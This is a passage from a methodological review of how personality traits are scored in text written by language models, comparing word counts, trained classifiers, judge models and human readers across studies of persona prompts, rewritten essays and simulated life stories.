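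The last option is to check the scores against behaviour in another task. A researcher could put agents with agreeable personas into a game where they can share money or keep it, and see whether those with the most agreeable language share the most. Behaviour across situations is closest to what psychologists mean by a trait. But each trait needs its own task, and a mismatch between language and behaviour would be hard to interpret. The word-based score could be wrong, or the model might write agreeably and play selfishly because it has no stable trait.

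Readers' ratings seem the best standard for checking a judge model, because the judge also rates what the text shows. The assigned persona is a useful supplement when researchers confirm on a sample that readers can see it. Only the behavioural criterion could support a claim about the writing model's disposition beyond the text.

### People's essays, rewritten by models

Researchers can avoid the problem of defining *T* by starting with text written by people. *Secret Keepers* (Sourati, Ozcan and colleagues, 2024) used 2,348 stream-of-consciousness essays whose writers had completed the Big Five Inventory. GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Gemini rewrote every essay under two neutral prompts, one asking for better syntax and grammar and the other for a rephrased text. Rewriting an essay doesn't change its writer's traits, so any change in the scores comes from the rewriting.

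Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers on the original essays to label authors as high or low on each trait. Some classifiers used TF-IDF, a form of word counting that gives more weight to words found in few texts, and others used embeddings or a neural network. The researchers then tested the classifiers on new essays, in both original and rewritten form. The average F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, fell from .658 on the originals to .602 on the rewritten versions. Most classifiers showed no statistically significant drop, and the researchers describe the overall loss as slight.

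The drop looks larger when compared with random guessing. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) reports the same two averages with a random baseline of .514, so the classifiers' advantage over guessing fell from .144 to .088, or by nearly 40%. Part of that fall may be an artefact, because the 2024 analysis kept only training runs that had beaten chance on the original essays, which inflates the original scores. Because the averages are identical, the two papers shouldn't count as independent tests.

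The few significant changes occurred mostly in logistic regression on TF-IDF features, the classifier in the study that most resembles a weighted word list. The combined results for all the classifiers may therefore overstate the validity of word-count scores.

#### Which cues survived

The 2024 study also correlated word categories with the authors' questionnaire scores, before and after rewriting. The last column gives the range over three models and two prompts:

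| Trait and word category | Original essays | Rewritten essays |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion and affiliation words, such as "friend" | .11 | .09 to .13 |
| Neuroticism and negative emotion | .19 | .15 to .21 |
| Neuroticism and "I" | .15 | −.02 to .16 |
| Agreeableness and swearing | −.12 | −.08 to −.03 |
| Conscientiousness and swearing | −.11 | −.09 to −.01 |
| Openness and long words | .09 | −.01 to .07 |

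The links that survived mostly concern what people wrote about, while the weakened links concern how they wrote. One essay's author regrets a weekend spent partying instead of studying, and both rewrites that Sourati and colleagues print still mention the partying. But if a model gives everyone longer words and tones down everyone's swearing, those features no longer distinguish one author from another. The choice of model and prompt matters too, since the link between neuroticism and "I" disappeared only when Gemini rephrased the essays.

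Some apparent losses reflect only a small change in the correlation. With 2,348 essays and a correction for 120 tests, a correlation had to reach about .07 to count as significant. The correlation between openness and long words fell from .09 in the original essays to .07 after Gemini corrected the grammar, which was enough to make it non-significant. But its average over all six versions is only about .03, which suggests a real loss. The correlation between extraversion and social words was only .07 in the original essays. The 2024 paper's conclusion lists it among the correlations that rewriting removed, but the 2025 paper lists it as preserved.

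#### Less variety and a shifted average

The 2025 paper gives a reason why cues of style weaken, which is that rewriting by a model can make texts more alike. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer-science abstracts from before ChatGPT. The variance in the complexity of the writing fell significantly in 10 of 12 comparisons using the same two kinds of prompt, by about 18% to 50%. The clearest exception was Llama 3 correcting the grammar of abstracts, where the variance rose by about 23%, though not significantly. Less variety doesn't have to make a score less valid, since rewriting could remove noise along with the signal, but together with the weaker cues and less accurate classifiers, it fits a smaller *b*.

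The same paper has more direct evidence of a shift in *a*. When rewriting turned a correct classification into a wrong one, the errors were more often towards high openness, high agreeableness and low extraversion. The effect was small for the first two traits and medium for extraversion (a standardised difference of .52). The essay writers' extraversion hadn't changed, so comparing the rewritten essays with human norms would have made the writers look too introverted.

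None of this settles whether the scores stay valid for text that a model writes from scratch. In a rewritten essay, a person with a measured trait chose to mention the party, and the model only has to leave it in. When GPT-5.2 plays Alice, the persona prompt and the model's training determine whether the text mentions a party. *b* could be smaller in such text because no human trait shapes the content, or larger because the model fills the text with obvious cues.

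### How the style of model text shifts the scores

Several recent comparisons suggest that *a* will usually differ. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays that language models wrote or edited scored higher than human ones on LIWC's "analytic" measure of formal and logical writing, and editing removed the first-person voice. In *Psycholinguistic Analyses in Software Engineering Text* (2025), models' answers to programming questions on Stack Overflow were more formal, analytic and positive than people's. *Large Language Models Penetration in Scholarly Writing and Peer Review* (2025) reports that GPT-4o tends to use words of ten or more letters in abstracts and peer reviews. Earlier research summarised in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) found that model text has a narrower vocabulary and less negative emotion than human text.

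Many of these features are also personality cues in human writing. If a model wrote with a perfectly average personality but in this style, a word-based score that used human norms would probably be wrong in predictable directions:

| Feature of model text | Likely error under human norms |
|---|---|
| More long words | Openness too high |
| Less negative emotion | Neuroticism too low, conscientiousness and agreeableness too high |
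| Fewer first-person pronouns | Neuroticism too low |
| More positive wording | Extraversion and agreeableness too high |

The rewriting results are consistent with this for openness and agreeableness, but for extraversion the classifiers' errors were in the opposite direction. The classifiers used many more features than these four, so correcting a score for a few known differences in style could easily make it less accurate.

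A single correction for model-written text wouldn't work, because the way its scores differ from those of human text depends on the model and the genre. *Decoding AI Authorship* (2026) compared Walt Whitman's poetry with imitations by three models using LIWC's "authentic" score, which is meant to reflect honest, personal writing. The imitations scored as more authentic than the originals, with medians between 84 and 93 compared with Whitman's 60. For Donald Trump's tweets, the imitations by GPT-4o and Gemini had significantly less complex structure than the originals, but those by Claude Sonnet 3.5 showed no significant difference.

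Studies disagree even on basic features, such as whether models use fewer content words than people. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* summarises research that found fewer content words in model text. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that people used more of the very common words that carry little content in scientific writing, so the models' versions were denser. Scientific paraphrases and ordinary prose may differ in this respect.

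#### A baseline from the same model

A researcher can standardise the scores using the mean and standard deviation of the same model's baseline scores instead of human norms. The baseline scores come from replies the model writes to the same tasks, at about the same length but with no persona.

In the earlier example with a shifted *a*, if the model's neutral replies average 58, the quiet character's 54 is 4 points below that baseline and the outgoing character's 62 is 4 points above it. Both scores are then on the correct side of the baseline.

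Subtracting the baseline also removes any personality the model really shows by default. If an assistant is more agreeable than most people even without a persona, its neutral replies will still average zero on the new scale. The method can show whether a prompt changed the text, but not whether the model is more agreeable than people or than another model scored against its own baseline.

A persona can also change *a* by altering the kind of text. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) proposes that models trained on technical material learn a commanding style, which personality classifiers then score as extraversion. This hypothesis is about training data, but a persona prompt could plausibly have the same effect. A model playing a drill instructor, for example, would use many imperatives whether or not the character was sociable, and a comparison with neutral replies from the same model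 wouldn't correct for them. It would be better to compare a quiet drill instructor with a talkative one, since both give orders.

### Whether a score still follows the trait

A baseline can correct for *a*, but it can't restore a lost *b*. Alsadhan (2026), in *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?*, tested *b* more directly by training classifiers on either human or model text and applying them to the other. Alsadhan prompted six models to write English tweets conveying ten emotions and short Arabic texts conveying the Big Five traits, without naming the emotion or trait or using a direct synonym.

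| Trained on | Tested on | F1 for emotion (English) | F1 for personality (Arabic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | Human text | .77 | .45 |
| Human text | Model text | .18 | .54 |
| Model text | Model text | .77 | .83 |
| Model text | Human text | .21 | .51 |

The emotion classifier trained on people's writing performed close to chance on model text, where guessing among ten emotions would give an F1 of roughly .10. The classifier trained on model text did as well on such text as the human-trained one did on people's writing, so the model's tweets did contain consistent signs of the assigned emotions, but these differed from the signs in people's writing. A human-trained score can therefore fail even when the model has expressed what the prompt asked for.

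The prompts may have caused much of this failure, because they kept the models from writing "happy" in a happy tweet, which people are free to do. The human texts also came from four datasets covering different emotions, so the classifier may have learned some differences between the datasets as well as between the emotions.

For personality, by contrast, the human-trained classifier did slightly better on model text than on human text, despite the abstract's general statement that human-trained classifiers perform poorly on model text. This isn't strong evidence of transfer, because the classifier did poorly on both and had only 1,335 human texts to learn from. Its results varied by model, from .29 for LLaMA 3 to .53 for Mistral, but Alsadhan warns that the dataset is too small for firm comparisons between models. Both classifiers were fine-tuned neural networks, so a word list could do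 better or worse.

Model text may also contain little variation to detect. Varadarajan, Giorgi and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistent Lack of Variance of Psychological Factors*, inferred psychological traits from human and model text in several datasets. The model texts all seemed to come from much the same "average" person, and their low variation alone distinguished them from human writing. The models may have expressed similar traits throughout, or the methods may have missed differences because *b* was small.

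Either explanation would weaken the correlation between a word-based score and a judge. In the earlier example, the score correlated .41 with a trait whose standard deviation was 1. If the trait's standard deviation across a model's texts is only .3, the correlation falls to about .13, even though *a*, *b* and the error are unchanged. A weak correlation on ordinary assistant replies is therefore poor evidence that a score has failed to transfer. Persona prompts make a fairer test because they produce texts that vary more on the trait.

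### Are models really less open than people?

*Unstructured Minds, Predictable Machines* (Dzhubaeva, Trinley and Pissani, 2025) shows how hard it is to separate a real difference from a measurement error. The researchers gave two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and a version of DeepSeek-R1 of the same size, the first half of each of more than 2,000 stream-of-consciousness essays from the collection that Sourati and colleagues used. They asked the models to continue each essay in the same style for 24 sentences. One of the two prompts included the essay author's Big Five labels. A ready-made classifier then scored the continuations from 0 to 1, including both the DeepSeek model's first draft and the version it wrote after reasoning.

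| Text | E | N | A | C | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human essays | .43 | .36 | .80 | .37 | .49 |
| Llama, no traits given | .89 | .40 | .30 | .34 | .30 |
| Llama, traits given | .90 | .34 | .33 | .35 | .27 |
| DeepSeek's first draft, traits given | .96 | .26 | .31 | .34 | .21 |
| DeepSeek after reasoning, traits given | .32 | .33 | .96 | .25 | .18 |

Openness was lower in every model condition, including the two not shown here. Dzhubaeva and colleagues conclude that the models lack the creativity and wandering quality of human thought. This is plausible, since a prompt to continue an essay for exactly 24 sentences does little to encourage wandering, and other studies have found models' stories formulaic. The researchers also say that people scored higher than all the models on agreeableness, but their results contradict this.

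The classifier may instead have reacted to the models' polish, but two observations count against the simplest version of that explanation. Llama's continuations without trait labels were as easy to read as the human second halves (83.8 and 83.5 on a standard 100-point scale), yet their openness score was only .30. And when models polished whole essays from this collection, the predictions of Sourati and colleagues' classifiers moved towards high openness. But different classifiers could react differently, and reading ease is only one aspect of polish.

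The classifier is a more likely source of trouble. Its developer, Elsaman, based it on a 20-item questionnaire, and the example input on its model card is a list of questionnaire answers, not ordinary prose. The card reports 97.7% accuracy but no test on essays. The output for the card's example also looks wrong. The imaginary respondent strongly agrees with being "the life of the party" and strongly disagrees with keeping in the background. Scored by hand, the answers give 18 out of 20 for extraversion and 9 out of 20 for neuroticism, but the classifier gives 6% for extraversion and 100% for neuroticism. If the trait labels are mixed up, the openness column may not contain openness scores.

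The scores also follow an odd pattern, with one trait close to .9 or above in each model condition and the other four at or below .40. DeepSeek's reasoning seems to turn an extravert into an agreeable introvert, because the extraversion and agreeableness scores almost exactly swap. According to the classifier's model card, a score of 100% marks the "dominant" personality type, so the classifier may be picking one trait and giving the rest a low background value. Openness would then be low whenever the classifier picked another trait. Dzhubaeva and colleagues urge caution about the size of the shift.

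Another weakness is that the human baseline comes from the first halves of the essays, while the models wrote second halves. People's own second halves had shorter sentences and were easier to read than their first halves, so their openness scores could also differ.

#### A test that could tell

A better study would use a classifier with known validity on essays and start with the human second halves:

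1. Check that the classifier's openness scores for these texts correlate with the authors' questionnaire results. If they don't, there is no point in going on.
2. Have a model polish the same texts without changing their content. The authors' openness stays fixed, so any change in the average score is a shift in *a*.
3. Ask readers who don't know the source to rate the openness of the originals, the polished versions and the models' continuations.

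Suppose the originals average .49 on openness and the continuations .30. If the polished versions also fall to about .30 and readers see no difference between the three groups, polish explains the gap. If the polished versions stay near .49 and readers also find the continuations less open, the difference is probably in what the models wrote.

Comparing averages would still leave *b* unknown, and the existing results give some reason for concern about it. DeepSeek's first drafts averaged .96 for extraversion when the prompt included the author's traits. The reported effect size implies that the individual scores had a standard deviation of only about .08. If about half the authors were labelled introverts, the average scores for introverts and extraverts differed by at most .16. Either DeepSeek largely ignored the labels or the classifier failed to detect their effect. Human ratings of a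 few dozen drafts from each group would help show which.

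## Studies that score the same model text in several ways

Since 2023, several teams have used word counts, trained classifiers, human readers and judge models to score the same model-written text. Most compared each method's scores with the persona prompt but did not compare the methods with each other, which is the comparison needed to check a judge.

Suppose two dialogues come from an agreeable persona and two from a disagreeable one. A judge scores the agreeable pair 4 and 5 and the disagreeable pair 1 and 2. A word count scores the same dialogues, in the same order, 6 and 5, then 3 and 2. Both methods score the agreeable pair higher, but they rank the dialogues within each pair in opposite orders, which the averages don't show. The shared direction shows that the prompt changed the text in ways both methods detect. Researchers have to compare the scores text by text to find out whether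 a word count can expose a judge's mistakes on particular texts.

### Early tests on models since replaced

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, scored model-written status updates with Apply Magic Sauce, an online predictor trained on Facebook users. Their persona prompts set one trait at a time to one of nine levels, using adjectives such as "silent" and "talkative" with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely". Five traits, nine levels and 50 short biographies made 2,250 prompts, from which the models wrote up to 1.125 million updates. The table gives the Spearman correlation, which uses ranks instead of raw scores, between the prompted level and the predictor's score:

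| Trait | Flan-PaLM 540B | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .47 | .76 | .84 | .82 |
| Conscientiousness | .68 | .72 | .77 | .81 |
| Extraversion | .76 | .85 | .84 | .83 |
| Agreeableness | .77 | .79 | .84 | .89 |
| Neuroticism | .72 | .77 | .77 | .74 |

This is good evidence that a human-trained score can track a trait in model text, so *b* in the transfer equation was clearly above zero here. The one weak result was openness in Flan-PaLM. It probably comes from Flan-PaLM's writing, since the predictor detected openness well enough in the other three models' updates.

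The conditions were about as favourable as possible, though. Each persona wrote a great many status updates, the kind of text the predictor was trained on, and the prompts described extremes that few people reach, which raises correlations. The table also covers only the trait that each prompt targeted, so it doesn't show whether an "extremely agreeable" persona also scored high on conscientiousness, as Park and colleagues' results for people would suggest.

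Serapio-García and colleagues also gave the same personas a personality questionnaire. The answers correlated .67 with the predictor's scores on average, compared with .38 in people. They take this as evidence that the questionnaire captures a model's personality well. But the same adjectives in the prompt shaped both the answers and the updates, whereas Facebook users write without such a prompt. The study compared scores persona by persona, which most later studies don't do, but it didn't include a judge model.

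Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *PersonaLLM*, brought in human readers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each played 320 characters, ten for every combination of high and low on the five traits, and each character wrote a personal story of about 800 words. The researchers ran LIWC-22 on the stories and looked for categories whose frequency had a significant link to an assigned trait. They then counted how many of the links found in 2,467 people's essays also turned up in the stories. Separately, five people read 32 of GPT-4's stories and rated the writer's personality. The last column correlates those ratings with the characters' own questionnaire scores:

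| Trait | Links in human essays | Shared by GPT-3.5 | Shared by GPT-4 | Readers' ratings and questionnaire scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 18 | 16 | 10 | .64 |
| Agreeableness | 23 | 16 | 13 | .33 |
| Conscientiousness | 31 | 1 | 11 | .26 |
| Neuroticism | 27 | 7 | 15 | .23 |
| Openness | 36 | 2 | 17 | .22 |

GPT-4's stories showed roughly half of the links between word use and personality found in human writing, for every trait except conscientiousness. Judging by LIWC's word counts, neuroticism was about as detectable as extraversion, but readers' ratings followed extraversion closely and neuroticism hardly at all. A single reader's guess about neuroticism was close to chance.

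The two results don't conflict, because across 320 stories a difference in word use can be statistically significant yet too small to notice in any one story. The overlap counts are also hard to interpret alone. A category that rises or falls by chance will match the human direction half the time, and the counts don't show how many links between traits and word categories were the opposite of those found in people. In at least one case, GPT-3.5's neurotic characters used fewer sadness words, while neurotic people use more.

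Jiang and colleagues also found a cue that looks like a stereotype. Conscientious characters used more achievement words, such as "work" and "better", but the human essays show no significant link between conscientiousness and those words. Achievement words would raise the conscientiousness score from an index built on what psychologists expect, and very probably the score from a language model judge, but not a score from weights fitted to the human essays.

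GPT-4 also judged its own stories. It identified the assigned extraversion in 97% of the 32 stories, against 84% for a majority vote of the human readers, a difference of four stories. For agreeableness, the figures were 68% and 69%. GPT-4 also gave every story 5 out of 5 for cohesiveness, so it was not a strict judge of its own work. The human readers' extraversion ratings correlated .64 with the characters' scores when they did not know that an AI had written the stories, but only .42 when they did, which matters for any study that uses human readers as the standard.

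In their main analyses, Jiang and colleagues compared the LIWC results and the raters' scores separately with the assigned personalities. A story-by-story correlation between the two would have been very imprecise anyway, because the raters scored only 32 stories.

### A classifier trained on the personas' own text

In *LLM Agents in Interaction*, Frisch and Giulianelli (2024) gave GPT-3.5 agents one of two personas. The "creative" persona was extroverted, agreeable, conscientious, neurotic and open to experience, and the "analytical" one was the opposite on all five traits. Each agent wrote a personal story, and the researchers counted the words in 62 LIWC categories. A simple classifier trained on those counts told the two personas apart with 98.5% accuracy in tenfold cross-validation.

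The classifier learned from stories by the creative and analytical personas and then sorted more stories by the same two, so it never had to use a cue that is related to personality in people. If every creative agent had written about the seaside and every analytical agent about an office, the classifier could have done just as well. Its accuracy measures separability, which is how reliably two groups of text differ. Validity requires that they differ in the way the trait predicts.

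High separability is also easy to reach with many categories. If *k* independent categories each differ by *d* standard deviations between two equally common personas, the best possible accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d\sqrt{k}}{2}\right)$$

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. With 62 categories, a difference of only .55 standard deviations in each is enough for 98.5%. LIWC's categories overlap, so the real differences must have been larger than that. Still, the classifier could be nearly perfect without a single category that separates the personas well.

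In Frisch and Giulianelli's study, the creative agents, whose prompt called them neurotic, used fewer negative-emotion words and more positive ones than the emotionally stable analytical agents. Neurotic people do the reverse. The neuroticism index described earlier, negative emotion minus positive emotion, would therefore have ranked the two personas in the wrong order, even though the classifier could tell them apart almost every time.

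This is probably because the prompt also made the creative agents agreeable and extroverted, and those traits have the opposite effect on emotion words. The two groups' questionnaire scores for neuroticism also overlapped, so GPT-3.5 may not have expressed much of it. Because the personas differ on all five traits, nobody can tell which trait produced which difference.

When each agent wrote its story in response to one by an agent of the other type, accuracy fell to about 66%. The creative agents now used more words for sadness and other negative emotions, much like their partners. The same problem arises when a judge rates one speaker in a dialogue, because some of that speaker's vocabulary comes from the other speaker.

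Frisch and Giulianelli scored the agents' stories only with LIWC and compared the results with each agent's questionnaire score. They found, for example, that agents with higher openness scores used fewer pronouns.

### Positive words under several traits

A classifier can also be trained on the same data as the model whose text it scores. *BIG5-CHAT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned language models on 846,304 Facebook posts labelled with trait scores, and used them to steer the replies in 100,000 short dialogues. To check the steering, the researchers trained a neural classifier on the same collection. It correctly labelled the trait as high or low in 93.8% of held-out human posts, 80.4% of posts by their own generator, and 59.2% of posts completed by GPT-4o-mini. Guessing would be correct about 50% of the time.

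The generator was trained on that collection, and its lead over GPT-4o-mini shows that it imitates the collection better, but doesn't establish that it expresses personality better. The classifier's 93.8% accuracy is also suspicious. By the arcsine formula given earlier, it corresponds to a correlation of about .98 from a single post, while the credible limits for predicting self-reports are below .50 even with far more material. The labels may come from an earlier text-based predictor instead of questionnaires, or the same people's posts may appear in both training and test data. Either way, the figure can't be the classifier's accuracy on people's measured traits.

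The sample dialogues are more useful, because they show a problem with every word-based score. In one, Sharif has helped a friend out of a difficult situation and asks how the friend is feeling. Li and colleagues print ten replies, one for the high end and one for the low end of each trait. "I'm feeling much better now" appears word for word in five of them: high openness, high conscientiousness, high extraversion, high agreeableness and low neuroticism.

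A miniature list of positive words makes the effect visible. It contains "thanks", "appreciate", "grateful", "better", "good", "support", "kindness", "amazing" and "celebrate". These are the percentages for each reply:

| Trait | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| Conscientiousness | 10.9% | 7.3% |
| Extraversion | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Agreeableness | 12.2% | 2.3% |
| Neuroticism | 2.0% | 10.0% |

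Positive words increase with conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and decrease with neuroticism. Researchers who counted them as a sign of extraversion would rate the agreeable reply as more extraverted than the extraverted one, which is a failure of discriminant validity. Li and colleagues' prompts set only one trait, so any rise in the other traits' scores was unrequested.

The exact percentages mean little, because they come from single replies of 26 to 51 words about a favour, which would prompt thanks from almost anyone. But the percentages fit Eichstaedt and colleagues' finding that, in people, emotion words had the strongest links with nearly every trait.

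More specific words help only up to a point. The extraverted reply proposes celebrating "with a drink", which seems a better cue for extraversion than gratitude, but the unconscientious reply also ends with an invitation to "grab a drink". A reader can tell that one friend wants to celebrate and the other wants to change the subject, while a word list scores both mentions of a drink the same. A language model judge has an advantage here if it uses that distinction and doesn't just score the warmer reply higher on every trait.

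### Three methods on the same dialogues

*Personality Expression Across Contexts* (Han, Kwon and Gratch, 2026) comes closest to a full comparison. It applied LIWC, a BERT-based classifier and a judge model to the same dialogues in four settings. One agent had a prompt that made it high or low on a single trait, and its partner had no personality prompt. They made small talk, argued over a refund, agreed on which of five artworks to save from a fire, or talked about something upsetting that had happened to the partner.

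For LIWC, Han and colleagues used only the categories that a meta-analysis by Koutsoumpis and colleagues had linked significantly to the trait, and compared the averages for agents high and low in that trait. The classifier combined BERT embeddings with psycholinguistic features and labelled each utterance as showing a trait or not. The judge rated the whole conversation from 1 to 5 on each trait, and its prompt described the setting. The classifier uses the same type of neural network as the judge and, to some extent, the same way of describing words as LIWC, so the three methods aren't fully independent.

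All three measures broadly followed the prompts. In all 68 comparisons (17 rows in four settings), the LIWC averages differed in the direction the authors list for humans. The classifier's labels mostly matched the intended trait, and the judge's scores differed significantly between high and low agents for most traits.

Han and colleagues give no correlation between any two of the methods, so the published study shows only that the methods agree in direction. They could have calculated correlations, since every dialogue could have a judge's score, a share of utterances labelled with the trait and a set of word percentages.

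Even in summary, the judge's and the classifier's results differ somewhat. The judge's scores showed the clearest personality differences in small talk and the artwork task, and weaker ones in the refund dispute and the supportive conversation. The classifier also separated the traits best in small talk, but it did about as poorly on the artwork task as on the refund dispute. The judge may have done better because it had information about the agents' goals, or it may have used that information to fill in behavior expected of an extravert. Dialogue-level scores and human ratings of a sample could help show which explanation is right.

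The LIWC results hardly vary between settings, which is odd because word counts normally depend heavily on the subject. Positive-emotion words made up 10.3% of what highly agreeable agents wrote in small talk, the refund dispute and the supportive conversation, and 10.4% in the artwork task. Even if the subject made no difference, sampling error alone would produce larger gaps than these unless each average came from roughly 370,000 words. For both agreeableness and conscientiousness, the swearing figures are exactly 0.0 for agents high in the trait and 1.0 for agents low in it in all four settings, which looks more like a yes-or-no flag than a percentage.

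Han and colleagues explain LIWC's limited variation by its use of different features for each trait. This might make traits hard to compare, but it can't explain why a single feature stays the same when the conversation changes from hobbies to a refund. Some processing step may have removed variation from the scores, and the LIWC results deserve less weight until someone rules that out.

#### Which way the neuroticism rows run

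The three neuroticism rows in Han and colleagues' LIWC table have a different problem. They appear here as columns, and each cell gives the average for the high condition, then the low condition:

| Setting | Negative emotion | "I" | All pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | 2.5, 4.3 | 5.2, 9.2 | 16.0, 23.1 |
| Refund dispute | 2.5, 4.1 | 5.2, 8.8 | 16.9, 22.7 |
| Artwork task | 2.5, 4.2 | 5.1, 8.7 | 16.3, 22.3 |
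| Supportive conversation | 2.5, 4.1 | 5.1, 8.6 | 16.1, 22.2 |

Taken at face value, Han and colleagues' results show that agents told to be anxious, moody and insecure used far fewer negative words than agents told to be calm. Neurotic people use more negative-emotion words and say "I" more often, and Jiang and colleagues found more negative wording among neurotic characters from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Han and colleagues are therefore wrong to list their result as having the same direction as the human finding.

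The most likely explanation is a reversed scale. Koutsoumpis and colleagues report their results for emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, and people high in emotional stability use fewer negative words. Han and colleagues seem to have copied that direction into rows labelled "neuroticism". If "high" in those rows means high stability, the word counts agree with the human evidence. The reversal would affect only the LIWC table, because the persona prompt and the judge's scale both run from calm at the low end to anxious at the high end.

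The other possibility is that the anxious agents did write more cheerfully. This is hard to believe, since the classifier's and the judge's scores generally matched the prompts, and Han and colleagues describe the emotional tone of highly neurotic agents as more negative. Counting the negative words in a few of the original dialogues would show whether they did.

The word counts appear to contradict the judge on neuroticism in every setting. If the label is wrong, correcting it would turn all twelve contradictions into agreements. Left uncorrected, it could lead anyone who uses the table to check a judge to conclude that word counts don't work on model text.

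With the label corrected, the rows also show that the word counts separate the traits poorly. In small talk, negative-emotion words made up 4.3% of the words used by neurotic agents and 3.9% of those used by agents low in conscientiousness, so this category alone barely distinguishes the two groups.

The interpretation of the row for tentative words depends on which human standard is used. Agents high in conscientiousness used fewer words such as "maybe", which matches how conscientious people describe themselves. But human observers tend to see hedging as a sign of conscientiousness, and the judge is also an observer. A judge that disagreed with the word count on this cue could therefore be making the same mistake as human observers.

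Han and colleagues also measured the agents' behaviour, which is a more demanding test than vocabulary. In the refund dispute, highly agreeable agents gave up more than 40% of their initial demand by the end, while disagreeable agents stayed below 10% for most of the conversation. For agreeableness, this behaviour was consistent with the agents' vocabulary. The agreement rates are weaker evidence. They are all multiples of ten, which suggests about ten dialogues per condition, so the rates of 90% for agreeable agents and 70% for disagreeable ones in the artwork task may differ by only two dialogues.

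### Prompt words in both scores

A word count and a judge can also agree because the model repeats language from its prompt. In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality*, annotators highlighted the words and phrases that suggested to them that a writer had a certain trait. The researchers looked at the most common verbs, nouns and adjectives in those passages and found that 16% of the linguistic patterns came from the prompts.

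Suppose a prompt describes a persona as "anxious", and the model writes "I'm anxious about everything". The word raises both any sensible count of negative emotion and the score from a judge looking for anxiety, though the model has done little more than copy an adjective. One such word in a 150-word reply raises the negative-emotion score by about two-thirds of a percentage point. Three raise it by two points, which is more than the difference between high and low neuroticism in Han and colleagues' table.

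Han and colleagues' judging prompt makes this worse. For the refund dispute, it describes the ends of the five scales with 24 adjectives, such as "sociable", "talkative" and "assertive" for high extraversion. All 24 also appear in the persona prompts, so the judge scored the text on the same qualities, under the same names, that the writing model had received. In Nagao and colleagues' study, the judging and persona prompts shared at most two words for any trait.

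The judge in the persona study, GPT-4o, had a different weakness. It was told to list keywords, phrases and other clues before deciding on a trait, and a word repeated from the prompt is the easiest clue to list. Three people also rated each of about 288 texts, so the judge's decisions can be compared with theirs text by text. When the researchers sorted the ratings into low, balanced, high and impossible to tell, the judge's F1 against the annotators was .78 for openness but only .50 for neuroticism. On the full scale from −2 to 2, its average error for neuroticism was 1.77 points, almost half the length of the scale. The annotators also agreed with one another least on neuroticism, so part of the difficulty is in the texts themselves. The researchers used TF-IDF, a word-based method, to see whether texts with similar vocabulary had similar prompted scores, but they didn't compare it with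 the judge.

Telling a model not to name its traits doesn't reliably stop it from doing so. Jiang and colleagues included that instruction, but about 97% of GPT-3.5's stories and 32% of GPT-4's still mentioned a trait. They gave human readers only stories without such mentions but didn't filter the stories for the LIWC analysis. Frisch and Giulianelli also found trait mentions in GPT-3.5's stories, such as "as an extrovert, I am".

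Only 16% of the patterns that annotators noticed came from the prompt, so copying can't account for everything they saw. A researcher can measure its effect by deleting the prompt's adjectives and their variants from the text, then rerunning the judge and the word count. If the two still agree, their agreement doesn't depend only on the copied words. Close synonyms would remain in the text, so this would remove only the crudest form of leakage.

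### Life stories recovered by language models

Much more impressive numbers come from Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic (2026), in *Stories of Your Life as Others*. They started with 290 real people who had completed the HEXACO-60, a questionnaire that measures six traits: honesty-humility and five that broadly resemble the Big Five. The procedure had three steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each person's answers, along with some biographical facts, into a personality description of about 1,000 words.
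2. GPT-4.1 played the person described and answered a 24-part life-story interview, producing about 8,000 words.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.6, without access to the description, read the interview and filled in the questionnaire as that person.

The recovered scores correlated .750 on average with the people's own questionnaire scores, ranging from .682 for conscientiousness to .825 for extraversion. Other combinations of three leading writers and three scorers averaged between .719 and .750. This kind of person-by-person comparison with real scores is not possible in any of the persona studies above.

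The study recovered personality from the stories using only language models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash), with no word-based trait score and no human raters. Its correlation of .750 is not comparable with the .38 that Park and colleagues' predictor achieved on Facebook, because Park and colleagues had to infer personality from whatever people happened to write. This study started with the answers to all 60 questions, and the correlation measures how much of that information remained after it was turned into a description, then a story, then questionnaire answers again. Scoring the description directly gave .88, so turning it into a story lost relatively little.

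For the same people's real conversations, the correlations with their questionnaire scores ranged from about .05 to .42, depending on the trait. A large drop was to be expected because the conversations lasted only three minutes. Wigler and colleagues also had models rate ten qualities, such as warmth and vulnerability, in both the stories and the conversations. The ratings for nine of the ten qualities correlated significantly between the two, but the average correlation was only .18.

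They checked for one form of leakage. For every sentence in the stories, they calculated its word overlap with each questionnaire item, dividing the number of words the two shared by the number of distinct words across the two. No sentence exceeded .7, so the stories weren't copied from the questionnaire. But GPT-4.1 received the 1,000-word description, not the questionnaire, and this check doesn't test whether phrases from the description reappeared in the stories. If they did, the scorer could have picked them out without inferring anything from the events of the person's life.

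With no profile to follow, three leading models had default scores of about 5 out of 5 on honesty-humility and conscientiousness and close to 1 on emotionality. Writing a life story only partly softened these defaults. The defaults also distorted the recovered scores, and the pattern of distortion was almost the same for two different scoring models, with a correlation of .994. Wigler and colleagues attribute this similarity to what the models share in training. That is plausible, but both scorers read the same stories, so two accurate scorers would also agree if GPT-4.1 makes everyone sound honest and hard-working. Human readers could separate a bias in the stories from a bias in the scorers, which a second language model probably couldn't do.

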